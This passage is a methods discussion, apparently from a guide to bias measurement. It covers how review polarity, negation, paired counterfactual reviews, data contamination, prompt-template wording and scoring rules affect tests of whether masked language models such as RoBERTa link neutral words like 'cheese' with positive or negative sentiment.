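Negation is part of the explanation. People often criticise by denying a good quality, as in "not clean" or "not convincing", and negative reviews contained more negations than positive reviews in every collection. But only 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews came directly after a negation. To catch less direct forms, such as "nor is the food great", Aithal and Tan used BERT models they had fine-tuned to recognise the polarity of reviews. These models classified 65.2% of the sentences with positive words as negative.

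The remaining third or so of those sentences appear to be praise. The models classified 73.1% of all sentences in the negative reviews as negative, so a sentence with a positive word was still somewhat more likely than average to be favourable. Some positive words in negative reviews are used to criticise, while others are real compliments from an unhappy customer.

Negation complicates the word counts recommended above. "Great" may appear often in the negative reviews because people write "not great", and a simple count would not distinguish this from praise. A model that processes the whole review can take the negation into account, but it may still give some extra probability to words already in the text. That would make "great" more probable after negative reviews and narrow the gap that the test measures.

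Positive reviews are mixed too. In June 2026, Rajiv and colleagues reported how well Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified Amazon reviews in French and Japanese, using 250 positive and 250 negative reviews in each language. All three models classified 99.2% of the negative French reviews correctly, but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. In Japanese the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

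Between 67% and 79% of the positive French reviews that the models got wrong contained words such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). In these reviews, the customers were satisfied overall but mentioned a problem. Each model made only 14 to 21 such errors. The labels came from star ratings, so some of the "errors" may be fair readings of the text.

Rajiv and colleagues also tested mDeBERTa, a smaller model that, like RoBERTa, uses the text on both sides of a word. It had the opposite problem in Japanese, where it classified 92.4% of the positive reviews correctly but only 84.4% of the negative ones. Almost all the negative reviews it misclassified expressed the criticism indirectly or began with something favourable. Reviews that clearly represent both sentiments for one model may therefore represent one of them less clearly for another.

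A researcher can reduce the problem by using only one-star and five-star reviews and measuring how accurately the model classifies each group before scoring any words. If accuracy is much lower for one group, the gap between the groups will understate the difference between clear praise and clear criticism. Dropping the misclassified reviews would make the two groups more distinct, but the results would then apply only to texts that the model classifies correctly.

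### Paired reviews

A more thorough way to control for topic is to use the same reviews in both groups, changed only in polarity. To make such pairs, Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the IMDB reviews and selected 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They asked online workers to reverse each review's polarity while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers inspected every edit and rejected about 2%. The final set has 2,440 pairs, or 4,880 reviews, which is enough to replace the 4,000 reviews of the 2022 test.

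Workers mostly made small edits, such as replacing adjectives, adding qualifying phrases, putting words in sarcastic quotation marks or changing the rating. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes" became "one of the wildest ever scenes", and 3 stars out of 10 became 8. The film, the plot and the actors stayed the same. If a review mentions cheese, both versions usually mention it, so the topic comes up about equally often in both groups. When Kaushik and colleagues trained their simple classifiers on both versions together, "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Matched guise probing, a method for studying prejudice against dialects, similarly compares a model's responses to paired texts.

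Edited reviews are less natural than ordinary ones. A BERT model trained to tell them from the originals was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Half of the originals were positive and half negative, so the positive and negative groups contain equal numbers of edited reviews, and any general oddness affects both alike. The edits could still differ by direction, for example if workers used sarcasm to turn praise into criticism but not the reverse. To check for this, a researcher can score a word separately on the pairs with positive originals and the pairs with negative originals. If the word is linked more strongly to the same sentiment in both sets, the editing is unlikely to be the cause.

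The two reviews in a pair also differ in more than abstract polarity, because a verdict can be reversed in many ways. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review. On average, only about a quarter of the places that either worker changed were changed by both, and the share fell to 16% for the longest reviews. A word's lean could therefore depend on which edit is in the pair. Ideally, the researcher would check that the result holds across several edits of each review.

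*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes other kinds of pairs. In contrast sets, experts rather than online workers edit the IMDB reviews. The study's own method allows larger changes than a minimal edit. These can make a text read more naturally, but they also reintroduce differences in content.

Paired reviews are better for testing whether polarity itself changes a word's probability, but ordinary reviews better predict what the model will do in use, where topic and polarity occur together. If "cheese" scores as negative after ordinary film reviews but not after paired ones, the negative score probably comes from what bad reviews discuss. The pairs cover only films, so they can't show whether polarity itself has an effect in reviews of restaurants or car parts.

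### Memorised and machine-written reviews

The IMDB collection has been public since 2011, so many models may have been trained on its reviews. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, tested for this with multiple-choice questions. Each question contained an original review, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none". A model that consistently picks the originals has probably memorised their wording. Models tend to pick certain answer positions, so the researchers put the original in positions the model rarely chose.

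In samples of 100 reviews, the quiz estimated that GPT-4 had memorised about 82% of the IMDB test reviews and 80% of the Yelp reviews. The figures were lower for GPT-3.5 (46% to 55% for IMDB and about 13% for Yelp) and for Llama 2 (4% to 14% for IMDB and about 16% for Yelp). But when the researchers gave the models the beginning of a review and asked for the rest, none reproduced any of the reviews.

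The estimate for GPT-4 may be too high because GPT-4 wrote the altered versions, so it might have recognised its own style and picked the original by elimination. The researchers tested the quiz on texts that were not in the models' training data, and it wrongly reported at most 5% as memorised, but they did this only for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) also cites evidence that methods that do not search the training data fail to detect contamination accurately.

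A model may have been trained on the reviews even if it can't complete them. According to *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), models usually memorise a text word for word only after repeated exposure. If a large model was trained on web text, it is safest to assume that the text included some of the IMDB reviews, though nobody outside the company that trained the model can say how many. None of these experiments included RoBERTa.

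Memorisation would probably affect positive and negative reviews alike, so it should not create a lean by itself. It is a bigger problem for edited pairs, because a model that has memorised the original review may partly respond to the original verdict, which would shrink the gap between the two versions. Knowledge of the film can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), three recent models answered about 40% of questions on popular films correctly from the title and year alone, compared with 25% for guessing. A model with this knowledge may predict praise for a famous film even after a review that condemns it. Removing titles and names from the reviews would reduce this effect.

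Newer reviews avoid memorisation, but some of them are machine-written. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on the business review site Trustpilot. They compared the week before and the week after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices. Relative to verified reviews, which the site links to a confirmed purchase or experience, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points.

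The changes are small, and they do not show what share of all reviews is machine-written, because the method detects only the response to each release or price cut. They suggest that machine-written reviews may be more common in the negative group. Earlier studies summarised by Lerman and colleagues found machine-written reviews easier to read, but less specific and less emotional. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect style rather than polarity. Software does not filter out machine-written reviews reliably. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of books on Amazon, notes that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. Using only verified reviews is a simpler precaution, though a real customer can also ask a chatbot to write the review.

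Reviews written between 2020 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 are suitable for testing RoBERTa, which came out in July 2019. They are too recent to be in its training data, and few are likely to be machine-written. No such period exists for current models, because their training data may include any review from before ChatGPT. A researcher testing these models can instead ask people to write pairs of positive and negative reviews under supervision, and keep the texts offline until the test.

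## Writing the prompt, and how much its wording matters

Every review in the test ends with the same template, so a poor template can distort every score. Garg and colleagues tried three: "the review was [MASK]", "I [MASK] it." and "It was [MASK]." They chose "It was [MASK]." because they found that more context made bias harder to identify, since "the context dominates the prediction." They gave no figures for the other two templates, so readers can't tell whether "cheese" leaned as negative with them.

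Context may not be the whole explanation. "I [MASK] it." has as many words as "It was [MASK].", but different words fit its blank.

### What fits in the blank

The prompt "I [MASK] it." needs a verb that takes an object, such as "loved", "hated" or "returned". Most of the neutral words that Garg and colleagues list as biased are nouns or adjectives. Words like "cheese" and "deadly" can complete "It was [MASK].", but they have almost no probability in "I [MASK] it." after any review.

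"The review was [MASK]" also takes adjectives, but they describe the text rather than the film or the meal. A scathing review could accurately be called "negative", but also "excellent" if it was well written. A word of praise in the blank would therefore be weak evidence of a favorable verdict.

The word "it" is vaguer because it usually stands for whatever the review is about but can also refer to the last thing mentioned. If a one-star review ends "The waiter was rude, but at least the soup was delicious", then "It was [MASK]." probably refers to the soup, which makes praise more probable even though the review is negative. Starting the template with "Overall" should make this less common.

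The prompt's tense can matter as well. People write "it was" about a meal they have eaten and "it is" about a blender they still use, so "It was" after a product review may suggest that the customer has sent the product back.

Garg and colleagues print their template both with and without a full stop. The full stop means that the blank has to complete the sentence. Without it, the model may give much of the probability to punctuation, which leaves less for every target word. Anyone who repeats the test should include the full stop and report that they did.

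### Small changes in wording

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how much such details matter. They took templates from earlier bias studies on four tasks and reworded them by hand, for example by changing the tense, switching between active and passive voice, or adding a phrase. A small group of experts checked that the new versions kept the essential content. All the experiments used RoBERTa-base, one of the models Garg and colleagues tested.

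The task closest to the Sentiment Association Test was filling in a blank. The original template was "[person] is [trait]", where the person is a word such as "he" or "she". The researchers counted how many traits the model linked more strongly to men, using the score by Kurita and colleagues that adjusts for how common each word is.

| Template | Positive traits linked more to men | Negative traits linked more to men |
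|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |

The model appears to link most traits with women when the template uses "is" or "can be described as", and with men when it uses "was". But the wording shifts positive and negative traits together, and the two columns never differ by more than five percentage points, although which one is higher varies. A study of whether the model links men with good traits more than with bad ones would therefore have found little difference with any of the three templates.

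The Sentiment Association Test also compares a word's probability after positive reviews with its probability after negative ones. If a new wording makes "cheese" twice as probable after both kinds of review, the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. A wording is a problem only if it changes the two probabilities by different proportions.

Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording a template sometimes reversed the difference between groups. In one task, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was always that it might or might not. With the original template, the share of correct answers was 0.114 lower for sentences with female words than for those with male words. When the researchers put the sentences into the passive, the share was 0.175 higher for sentences with female words.

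In the sentiment task, a fine-tuned model rated sentences such as "The situation makes her feel angry", and the researchers tested whether the ratings differed between men and women. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. In 12 of these, the difference between men and women only gained or lost statistical significance, and in the other it changed direction. For two of the seven original templates, all six rewordings led to the same conclusion as the original.

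The threshold in the Sentiment Association Test can cause similar jumps. A word just above the threshold with one template may fall just below it with another, even though its score hardly changes. A comparison of templates should therefore use the scores as well as the lists of biased words.

Larger differences between prompts can also change a comparison. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue sentences about women and men and rated the toxicity of the results. When the continuations were ten tokens long, texts about women were 1.27 times as toxic as texts about men with short templates such as "The woman is the most", and 1.07 times as toxic with sentence openings from Wikipedia. At 50 tokens, the Wikipedia prompts gave the higher ratio, 1.43 compared with 1.23 for the templates.

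Some of the variation in such studies is noise unrelated to wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight language models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent questions. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype, the answer changed at least once. On a smaller set of stereotypes, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings, but they also changed in 6.3% of cases when the same question was asked three times, so wording added about four percentage points.

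A masked model such as RoBERTa gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding. Repeating the test with the same template and reviews therefore adds no information, and any change with a new template comes from the template.

### Naming what the test measures

Adding a single word to the prompt might matter. In their gender study, Shrestha and colleagues used six templates. Two described a person directly, as in "my mother is cautious". The other four included the word "personality", as in "she is known for her cautious personality", to make clear that a word like "clean" referred to character and not to hygiene.

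The bias score is positive when the model links a trait more strongly with men. For BERT-large, the templates without "personality" gave scores between 1.05 and 2.50 on nine groups of traits. The templates with "personality" gave scores between −0.32 and 0.33, and gender explained at most about 1% of the variation. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that these templates did not detect bias.

One possible reason is that "personality" removed an ambiguity that had inflated the scores. Another is that the word influenced the prediction so strongly that gender had little effect, which would match what Garg and colleagues reported about added context. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The templates with "personality" were also longer, and in three of the four the researchers had to blank out an extra pronoun that would have revealed the person's gender.

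The overall score depends on how many templates of each kind a researcher includes. Empathy scored 2.49 on templates without the word "personality", 0.07 on templates with it, and 0.99 on all six together. If four templates had omitted "personality" and two had included it, a simple average would have been about 1.7.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports a similar effect in more recent models, which used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test. The paper suggests that these models may have learned to recognise the format from training on earlier fairness tests. BERT-large had no such training, so its result needs a different explanation. In either case, the safest template for the Sentiment Association Test leaves out words such as "sentiment", "opinion" and "positive".

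### Labels that people usually leave out

Writers often mention a person's group only when it differs from what they expect readers to assume, a habit linguists call markedness. For example, they write "female CEO" for a woman but just "CEO" for a man. A bias test that inserts every group's label into the same sentence therefore produces some phrases that are rare in ordinary text.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, studied the effect on sentiment by inserting labels for six racial groups into sentences of known polarity, such as neutral definitions of occupations. They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on film reviews and used them to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

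On one of the three sets of sentences, most models mistook neutral or positive sentences for negative ones more often when the label was "White" than on average across groups. The other two sets showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Error rates were often higher for sentences labelled "African American" too. Four models gave similar results when the researchers asked them for the sentiment directly, without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause.

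Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against White people. They think the phrase is unusual because English texts rarely state that someone is White, but they did not test this explanation directly. Another possibility is that texts do mention the label when race is in dispute, and the model learns to link it with criticism.

The problem may be smaller in newer models. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of these errors averaged 0.207 in Llama-2-13B and 0.020 in Llama-3-8B. But Llama-3-8B was also more accurate (82% correct on one set of sentences, compared with 65% for Llama-2-13B), and making fewer errors limits how large the gap can be.

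The situations in which people use a target word could make it lean positive or negative in the Sentiment Association Test, but rarity alone would not, since a rare word is equally rare after positive and negative reviews. If "white" or "male" leans negative as a description of a person, this may be because people state these labels mainly in arguments. If the label appears in the reviews or the template, a researcher should include a version without it. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers thought text with no stated race probably showed the model's sentiment towards White people more accurately than text with the label.

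### Texts side by side

Other texts in the prompt can matter as much as the template. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used matched guise probing on 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English and versions of them in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other.

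The models already rated the African American versions less favourably when they processed each tweet alone. The gap grew for most traits when the prompt showed both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the gap in standard deviations rose by 52% on average. Labelling the dialects widened it further in two of the three models. The side-by-side effect was weaker in other versions of Llama.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found the same pattern across several bias tests. They either asked models about one person at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary, or asked them to choose between Mary and James. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always makes the stereotypical choice, a Llama-based model scored about 0.09 on one test of gender stereotypes when it judged statements separately, and 0.82 when it had to choose.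 The difference came mainly from questions where the prompt didn't give enough information to determine the answer. When the prompt did, comparison made no significant difference.

A forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference. If a model rates one answer slightly more suitable and always picks the higher-rated answer, it will pick the same one every time. A score near 1 then shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one.

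The Sentiment Association Test uses one review at a time, so its scores can't be compared with results from side-by-side tests. Putting several reviews into one prompt to save computing time would change what the test measures. Garg and colleagues may have used prompts with more than one review for their fine-tuned models, because the training method they followed adds example reviews to help the model. They don't say whether the prompt also included these examples when they scored the words.

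### When wording changes little

In some tasks the wording of the prompt hardly matters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had AI judges decide whether chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variation in the results, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from combinations of prompt and judge, so a new wording could change one judge's ratings without changing the average much. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

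These tasks have correct answers or fairly clear criteria. Judging how well "cheese" describes a film has neither, so the template's wording may have more influence. That would fit the finding by Marcuzzi and colleagues that comparison matters most when the prompt leaves the answer open.

Bias measurements can also stay similar when the prompt's wording changes. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) used 20 moral dilemmas to test whether revealing a person's identity moved six models' decisions for or against that person. The main pattern held across three other versions of the question. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), models rated people from 34 regions for warmth and competence, first with Chinese prompts and then with English ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was at least 0.75 for every model. GLM-5.2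 gave lower ratings overall in English but ranked the regions in a similar order. As with the traits in the table above, the wording changed the general level more than the pattern.

Models that can refuse to answer add another complication. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the intelligence of residents at 500 places around the world. They measured bias as the correlation between these ratings and infant mortality, so a negative value means lower ratings for poorer places. They then repeated the test with four changes to the prompt, including new descriptions of the topic and a reversed scale on which 0 was the highest rating.

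Changing the wording mainly affected how often GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, refused to answer. When the prompt gave only a place's coordinates, the model refused 10% of the questions in the original version and 61% with the reversed scale. With the new descriptions of the topic, it refused none. The correlation stayed negative in almost every version, but with place names and the reversed scale it weakened from −0.62 to −0.01. The model answered only 64% of those questions, and the places it rated may not be typical of the rest.

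The other model, Jev-1.14, never refused, and its correlations stayed between −0.72 and −0.90. Wongso and colleagues also asked both models to rate infant mortality itself, as a check with known answers. Jev-1.14 failed this check with the reversed scale, spreading its probability almost evenly over the possible ratings. Only this check showed that the model could mishandle that version of the prompt.

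RoBERTa gives every word a probability of filling the blank, even when the template makes no sense. This makes a bad template harder to notice, so checks with known answers are even more important.

### Choosing a set of templates

A researcher should write several templates before scoring any target words, and report the results for all of them. Choosing a template after seeing the scores makes it easy to keep the one with the most interesting result. Shrestha and colleagues report that studies of this kind commonly use two to five templates. They found their six by looking for common ways of describing people in Wikipedia sentences, with help from GPT-4. For the Sentiment Association Test, the closing sentences of real reviews would be a better source, as long as those reviews are not among the reference reviews.

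Messing requires that all versions of a prompt measure the same thing, because otherwise their average has no clear meaning. "The review was [MASK]" fails this requirement. A suitable set for adjectives might be:

- "It was [MASK]."
- "It felt [MASK]."
- "It seemed [MASK]."
- "Overall, it was [MASK]."
- "I found it [MASK]."

All five prompts describe the thing under review, end with the blank and contain no verdict of their own. Nouns need a separate set of prompts. "It reminded me of [MASK]." works with "cheese" and even "carrots", but it measures what a review brings to mind, so its scores shouldn't be averaged with those from the other five.

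Strongly positive and negative words can be used to check a template, because we already know which reviews they should be linked to. A template is unsuitable if "great" is not more probable after positive reviews, or "terrible" after negative ones. The researcher should set the rule for dropping a template in advance and apply it only to these check words.

An audit can use more templates without collecting more responses. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model, taking the average over 360 templates as the correct result. Audits with one template were off by 10.6 percentage points on average, while audits that spread the responses at random over all the templates were off by 1.9 points. Their templates also varied the task and the role the model had to play, so the benefit would probably be smaller for templates that differ only in wording.

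Some words will fit one template better than another, so natural sentences should get more weight, as they do when Shrestha and colleagues weight sentences by pseudo-perplexity. In one of their tests on RoBERTa-large, they found significant gender bias mainly in sentences with a pseudo-perplexity below 20. This only partly supports the weighting, because most of the sentences were in that range and significance is easier to reach with a larger sample. The weights also come from the model under test, so two models will weight the same sentences differently, and comparisons between models should include the unweighted results.

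### Separating the word from the template

A mixed model is a statistical method that can estimate how much of a score comes from the word and how much from the template. Shrestha and colleagues model gender as a fixed effect, a difference they want to estimate directly. They model template and word as random effects, treating them as samples from larger groups and estimating how much each group varies.

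For the Sentiment Association Test, let *s* be the score of word *w* with template *t*, with positive values for words that are more probable after positive reviews. A suitable model is

$$s_{wt} = \mu + W_w + T_t + \varepsilon_{wt}$$

with

$$W_w \sim N(0, \sigma_W^2), \quad T_t \sim N(0, \sigma_T^2), \quad \varepsilon_{wt} \sim N(0, \sigma_\varepsilon^2)$$

Here μ is the average score over all words and templates. W is how much a particular word differs from that average regardless of template, and it is the main result of the test. T is how much a template raises or lowers the scores of all words, and ε is whatever remains. Each σ² is a variance, which measures how widely these amounts differ.

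If the variance of T is large, the general level of the scores varies between templates, but the ranking of the words may still be reliable. If the variance of ε is large, the ranking may depend on the template. However, ε combines chance variation from the choice of reviews with an interaction, where a template affects one word more than others. For this reason, *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), which uses a model of the same form, warns against treating the remainder as pure noise.

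Separating the two requires more than one score for each pair of word and template. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across many languages, had to leave out one interaction because it had only one observation per combination. In the Sentiment Association Test, the researcher can randomly split the reviews into two halves and score each half separately. The statistical model can then include a term for the interaction, with its own variance σ²_WT.

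These variances show whether to add templates or reviews. Messing gives a general formula for the error of an average, and a simplified version for one word's average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_w) \approx \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_{WT}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}$$

where V is the number of templates, N is the number of reviews in each group, and σ²_R is the sum of the variances between reviews in the two groups. Suppose the two template variances add up to 0.04 and σ²_R is 2. With one template and 2,000 reviews of each kind, the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is 0.20. Doubling the number of reviews leaves it at 0.20. Using five templates with the original reviews cuts it to 0.09.

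Comparing each word with matched control words removes σ²_T, because a template shifts the target and control scores by the same amount. The interaction remains, and only using more templates can reduce its effect.

With five templates, the method gives only a rough estimate of how much templates vary in general, and researchers don't choose templates at random. A random effect also hides systematic differences between kinds of template. In the gender study, adding an interaction between gender and kind of template would have given separate gender differences for templates with and without "personality". This would have shown the contrast that the combined score of 0.99 for empathy hid.

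A test report should give the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Suppose "cheese" scores −0.30, −0.25, −0.35, −0.28 and +0.10 with five templates. The mean is −0.22, which looks like a moderate negative lean, but one template gives a positive score and deserves a closer look. Akyürek and colleagues recommend a table with a separate row for each set of prompts, which lets readers find such exceptions.

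## Turning probabilities into a score

Once the model has processed every review, the researcher has 4,000 probabilities for each target word, half from positive reviews and half from negative ones. Garg and colleagues use a short rule to turn these into a label for the word. The rule can treat positive and negative leans unequally, and it can label a whole list of neutral words negative because of a change unrelated to any one of them.

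### The decision rule

For a given word, let p̄₊ be the mean probability after positive reviews and s₊ the standard deviation of those probabilities. Let p̄₋ and s₋ be the same quantities for negative reviews. The word counts as positive if

$$\bar{p}_+ > \bar{p}_- + m\,s_-$$

and as negative if

$$\bar{p}_- > \bar{p}_+ + m\,s_+$$

A word that meets neither condition gets no label. The threshold m sets how far apart the means must be, and Garg and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

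Garg and colleagues call the standard deviation a "dynamic unit", which is useful because some words are thousands of times more probable than others. A gap of 10 per million is trivial for "great", but a word whose probability never exceeds 5 per million could not show a gap that large. They note that with a fixed unit, the test would find only the strongly biased words.

Rearranging the first condition shows what m measures:

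$$\frac{\bar{p}_+ - \bar{p}_-}{s_-} > m$$

The left side is Glass's delta, an effect size that the statistician Gene Glass devised for comparing experiments. It divides the difference between a treated group and an untreated group by the standard deviation of the untreated group. It does not show how certain the difference is, which also depends on the number of reviews, through the standard error. If both groups have the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference is

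$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{2000} + \frac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.032\,s$$

Half a standard deviation is therefore about 16 standard errors, a gap that chance in the choice of reviews would almost never produce. The rule is more likely to miss a small real association than to label a word because of chance. For example, it leaves a word unlabelled when the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, even though that is more than three standard errors and would occur by chance only about once in 600 tries.

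A word can also pass the lowest threshold and still have similar probabilities after both kinds of review. Suppose the probabilities follow a normal distribution and a word leans negative by exactly half a standard deviation. If the researcher picks one negative and one positive review at random, the word will be more probable after the negative one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a word with no lean. For a word that leans negative by 1.5 standard deviations, the figure is 86%.

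### Equal ratios, unequal verdicts

The rule measures a negative lean in standard deviations of the positive group, and a positive lean in standard deviations of the negative group. If the two groups vary by different amounts, a lean of the same size can pass in one direction and fail in the other. The invented example below gives probabilities per million, with m set at 0.5.

| | Mean (SD) after positive reviews | Mean (SD) after negative reviews | Higher mean must exceed | Verdict |
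|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 20 (20) | 32 (60) | 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 | Negative |
| Word B | 32 (20) | 20 (60) | 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 | None |

Both words are 1.6 times as probable after one kind of review as after the other. The only reason word A counts as biased and word B does not is that probabilities vary more after negative reviews in this example.

The problem arises when one kind of review makes a word's probability vary more, whatever its mean. It does not arise if the standard deviation grows with the mean, as it often does for probabilities. For example, if the standard deviation were 20 where the mean is 20, and 32 where the mean is 32, both words would need to exceed 30 and both would get a label. Garg and colleagues do not report standard deviations, so readers cannot tell whether the problem contributed to the larger number of negative words they found.

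Using one standard deviation for both directions removes the imbalance. Cohen's d, another effect size, divides by a standard deviation pooled from both groups, and gives words A and B leans of the same size, 0.27. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports its results as Cohen's d, and most of them are moderate or large by Cohen's guidelines.

Pooling also helps with a second weakness of the rule, that a handful of reviews can determine how a word is classified. Suppose a word has a mean probability of 10 per million after positive reviews, with a standard deviation of 8. Its probabilities have the same mean and standard deviation after 1,990 of the 2,000 negative reviews, but the other ten mention the word, and after those its probability is 5,000 per million. The mean after all the negative reviews is then 35 per million. Even at m = 1.5, the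 mean only has to exceed 22 per million, so the word counts as strongly negative because of 0.5% of the negative reviews.

The ten reviews raise the standard deviation of the negative group to about 350 per million, which would be a sign to the researcher that something is wrong. But the rule does not use that standard deviation to check for a negative lean. With the pooled standard deviation, the lean is only 0.1 standard deviations.

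### The log ratio

Probabilities that range over several orders of magnitude are easier to compare as ratios. The log ratio of a word is

$$r(w) = \log \frac{\bar{p}_+(w)}{\bar{p}_-(w)}$$

The score is zero if the word is equally probable after both kinds of review, positive if it is more probable after positive reviews, and negative if it is more probable after negative ones. With natural logarithms, word A scores −0.47 and word B scores 0.47, so equally strong associations in opposite directions get scores of the same size with opposite signs. A word that is twice as probable after positive reviews as after negative ones scores 0.69, whether it is common or rare.

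*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) applied a score of this form to gender. The score divides a word's probability near female words by its probability near male words, then takes the logarithm. The study computed it on both a model's training text and text the model generated, so the bias in the two can be compared. The Sentiment Association Test does not include this comparison.

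The log ratio is also the difference between two values of pointwise mutual information, the measure that Turney and Littman used, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones:

$$\log\frac{p(w \mid +)}{p(w)} - \log\frac{p(w \mid -)}{p(w)} = \log\frac{p(w \mid +)}{p(w \mid -)}$$

The prior probability p(w) appears in both fractions and cancels, so the researcher does not need to estimate it.

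Turney and Littman added 0.01 to their page counts to avoid dividing by zero when two words never occurred together. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a computer may round a very small one to zero. Calculating the logarithm directly from the model's scores, without first computing the probability, avoids this rounding.

A researcher can take the logarithm after or before averaging, and the two methods can give very different scores. In the example with ten unusual reviews, the logarithm of the ratio of averages is −1.25, a very strong negative lean. Taking the logarithm of each probability, averaging within each group and subtracting gives about −0.03. This second method gives each review equal weight, so its score reflects the typical review. The first is more sensitive to a few large probabilities, which may be useful if the reviews that produce them are the ones of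 interest.

Averaging the logarithms gives a fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per million the same weight as a fall from 1,000 to 10 per million, though the first may be noise. This is another reason to drop the words with the lowest prior probabilities. If the two methods disagree about a word, the researcher should look at the individual reviews that give it the highest and lowest probabilities.

### When the prior probability does not cancel

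The test compares the same word in two contexts, so the word's prior probability cancels. Methods that compare different words in the same context have to correct for each word's prior probability.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, made this correction when they tested whether BERT links "programmer" more strongly with men than with women. They divided the probability of each pronoun in "[MASK] is a programmer" by its prior in "[MASK] is a [MASK]" and compared the logarithms:

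$$\log\frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{programmer})}{p(\text{he})} - \log\frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{programmer})}{p(\text{she})}$$

The two priors belong to different words, so neither cancels.

Multiple-choice questions pose the same problem. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. If the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because few people write the country's name that way. Different ways of writing the right answer share its probability, and a rare one gets little of it.

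Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short piece of the prompt. For a sentence that begins "The bar closed because", they use only the word "because". They first tried dividing by the answer's probability with no context, but those estimates varied wildly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to produce them.

On SST-2, where the model classifies film-review sentences by choosing between two label words, the correction raised accuracy from 53.7% to 72.3% for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 63.6% to 71.4% for the largest one. Any test that bases its result on the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" after the same review needs a similar correction.

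The short text that supplies the prior can itself favour one answer. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting the model GPT-J with "N/A", which an earlier method used as a text without content, tilted its answers towards the positive label on sentiment tasks. Random words worked better, particularly if they came from the same kind of text as the task. In a test on hate speech, GPT-J favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral" after random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 after random words from the tweets in the dataset.

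Fei and colleagues build each neutral text from random words in the dataset, make it as long as the average input, and average the model's probabilities over 20 such texts. Dividing by this average improved classification scores by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. It also helped RoBERTa when the prompt contained no worked examples.

In the Sentiment Association Test, a word's baseline is its probability after random words from the reviews. The baseline shows which kind of review changes the word's probability, though dividing by it for both kinds would leave the log ratio unchanged. Word A has a probability of 20 per million after positive reviews and 32 per million after negative ones. If its baseline is 20, negative reviews make the word more probable and positive reviews have no effect. If its baseline is 32, positive reviews make it less probable and negative reviews have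 no effect. The random words should come from positive and negative reviews in equal numbers.

### A shift shared by all neutral words

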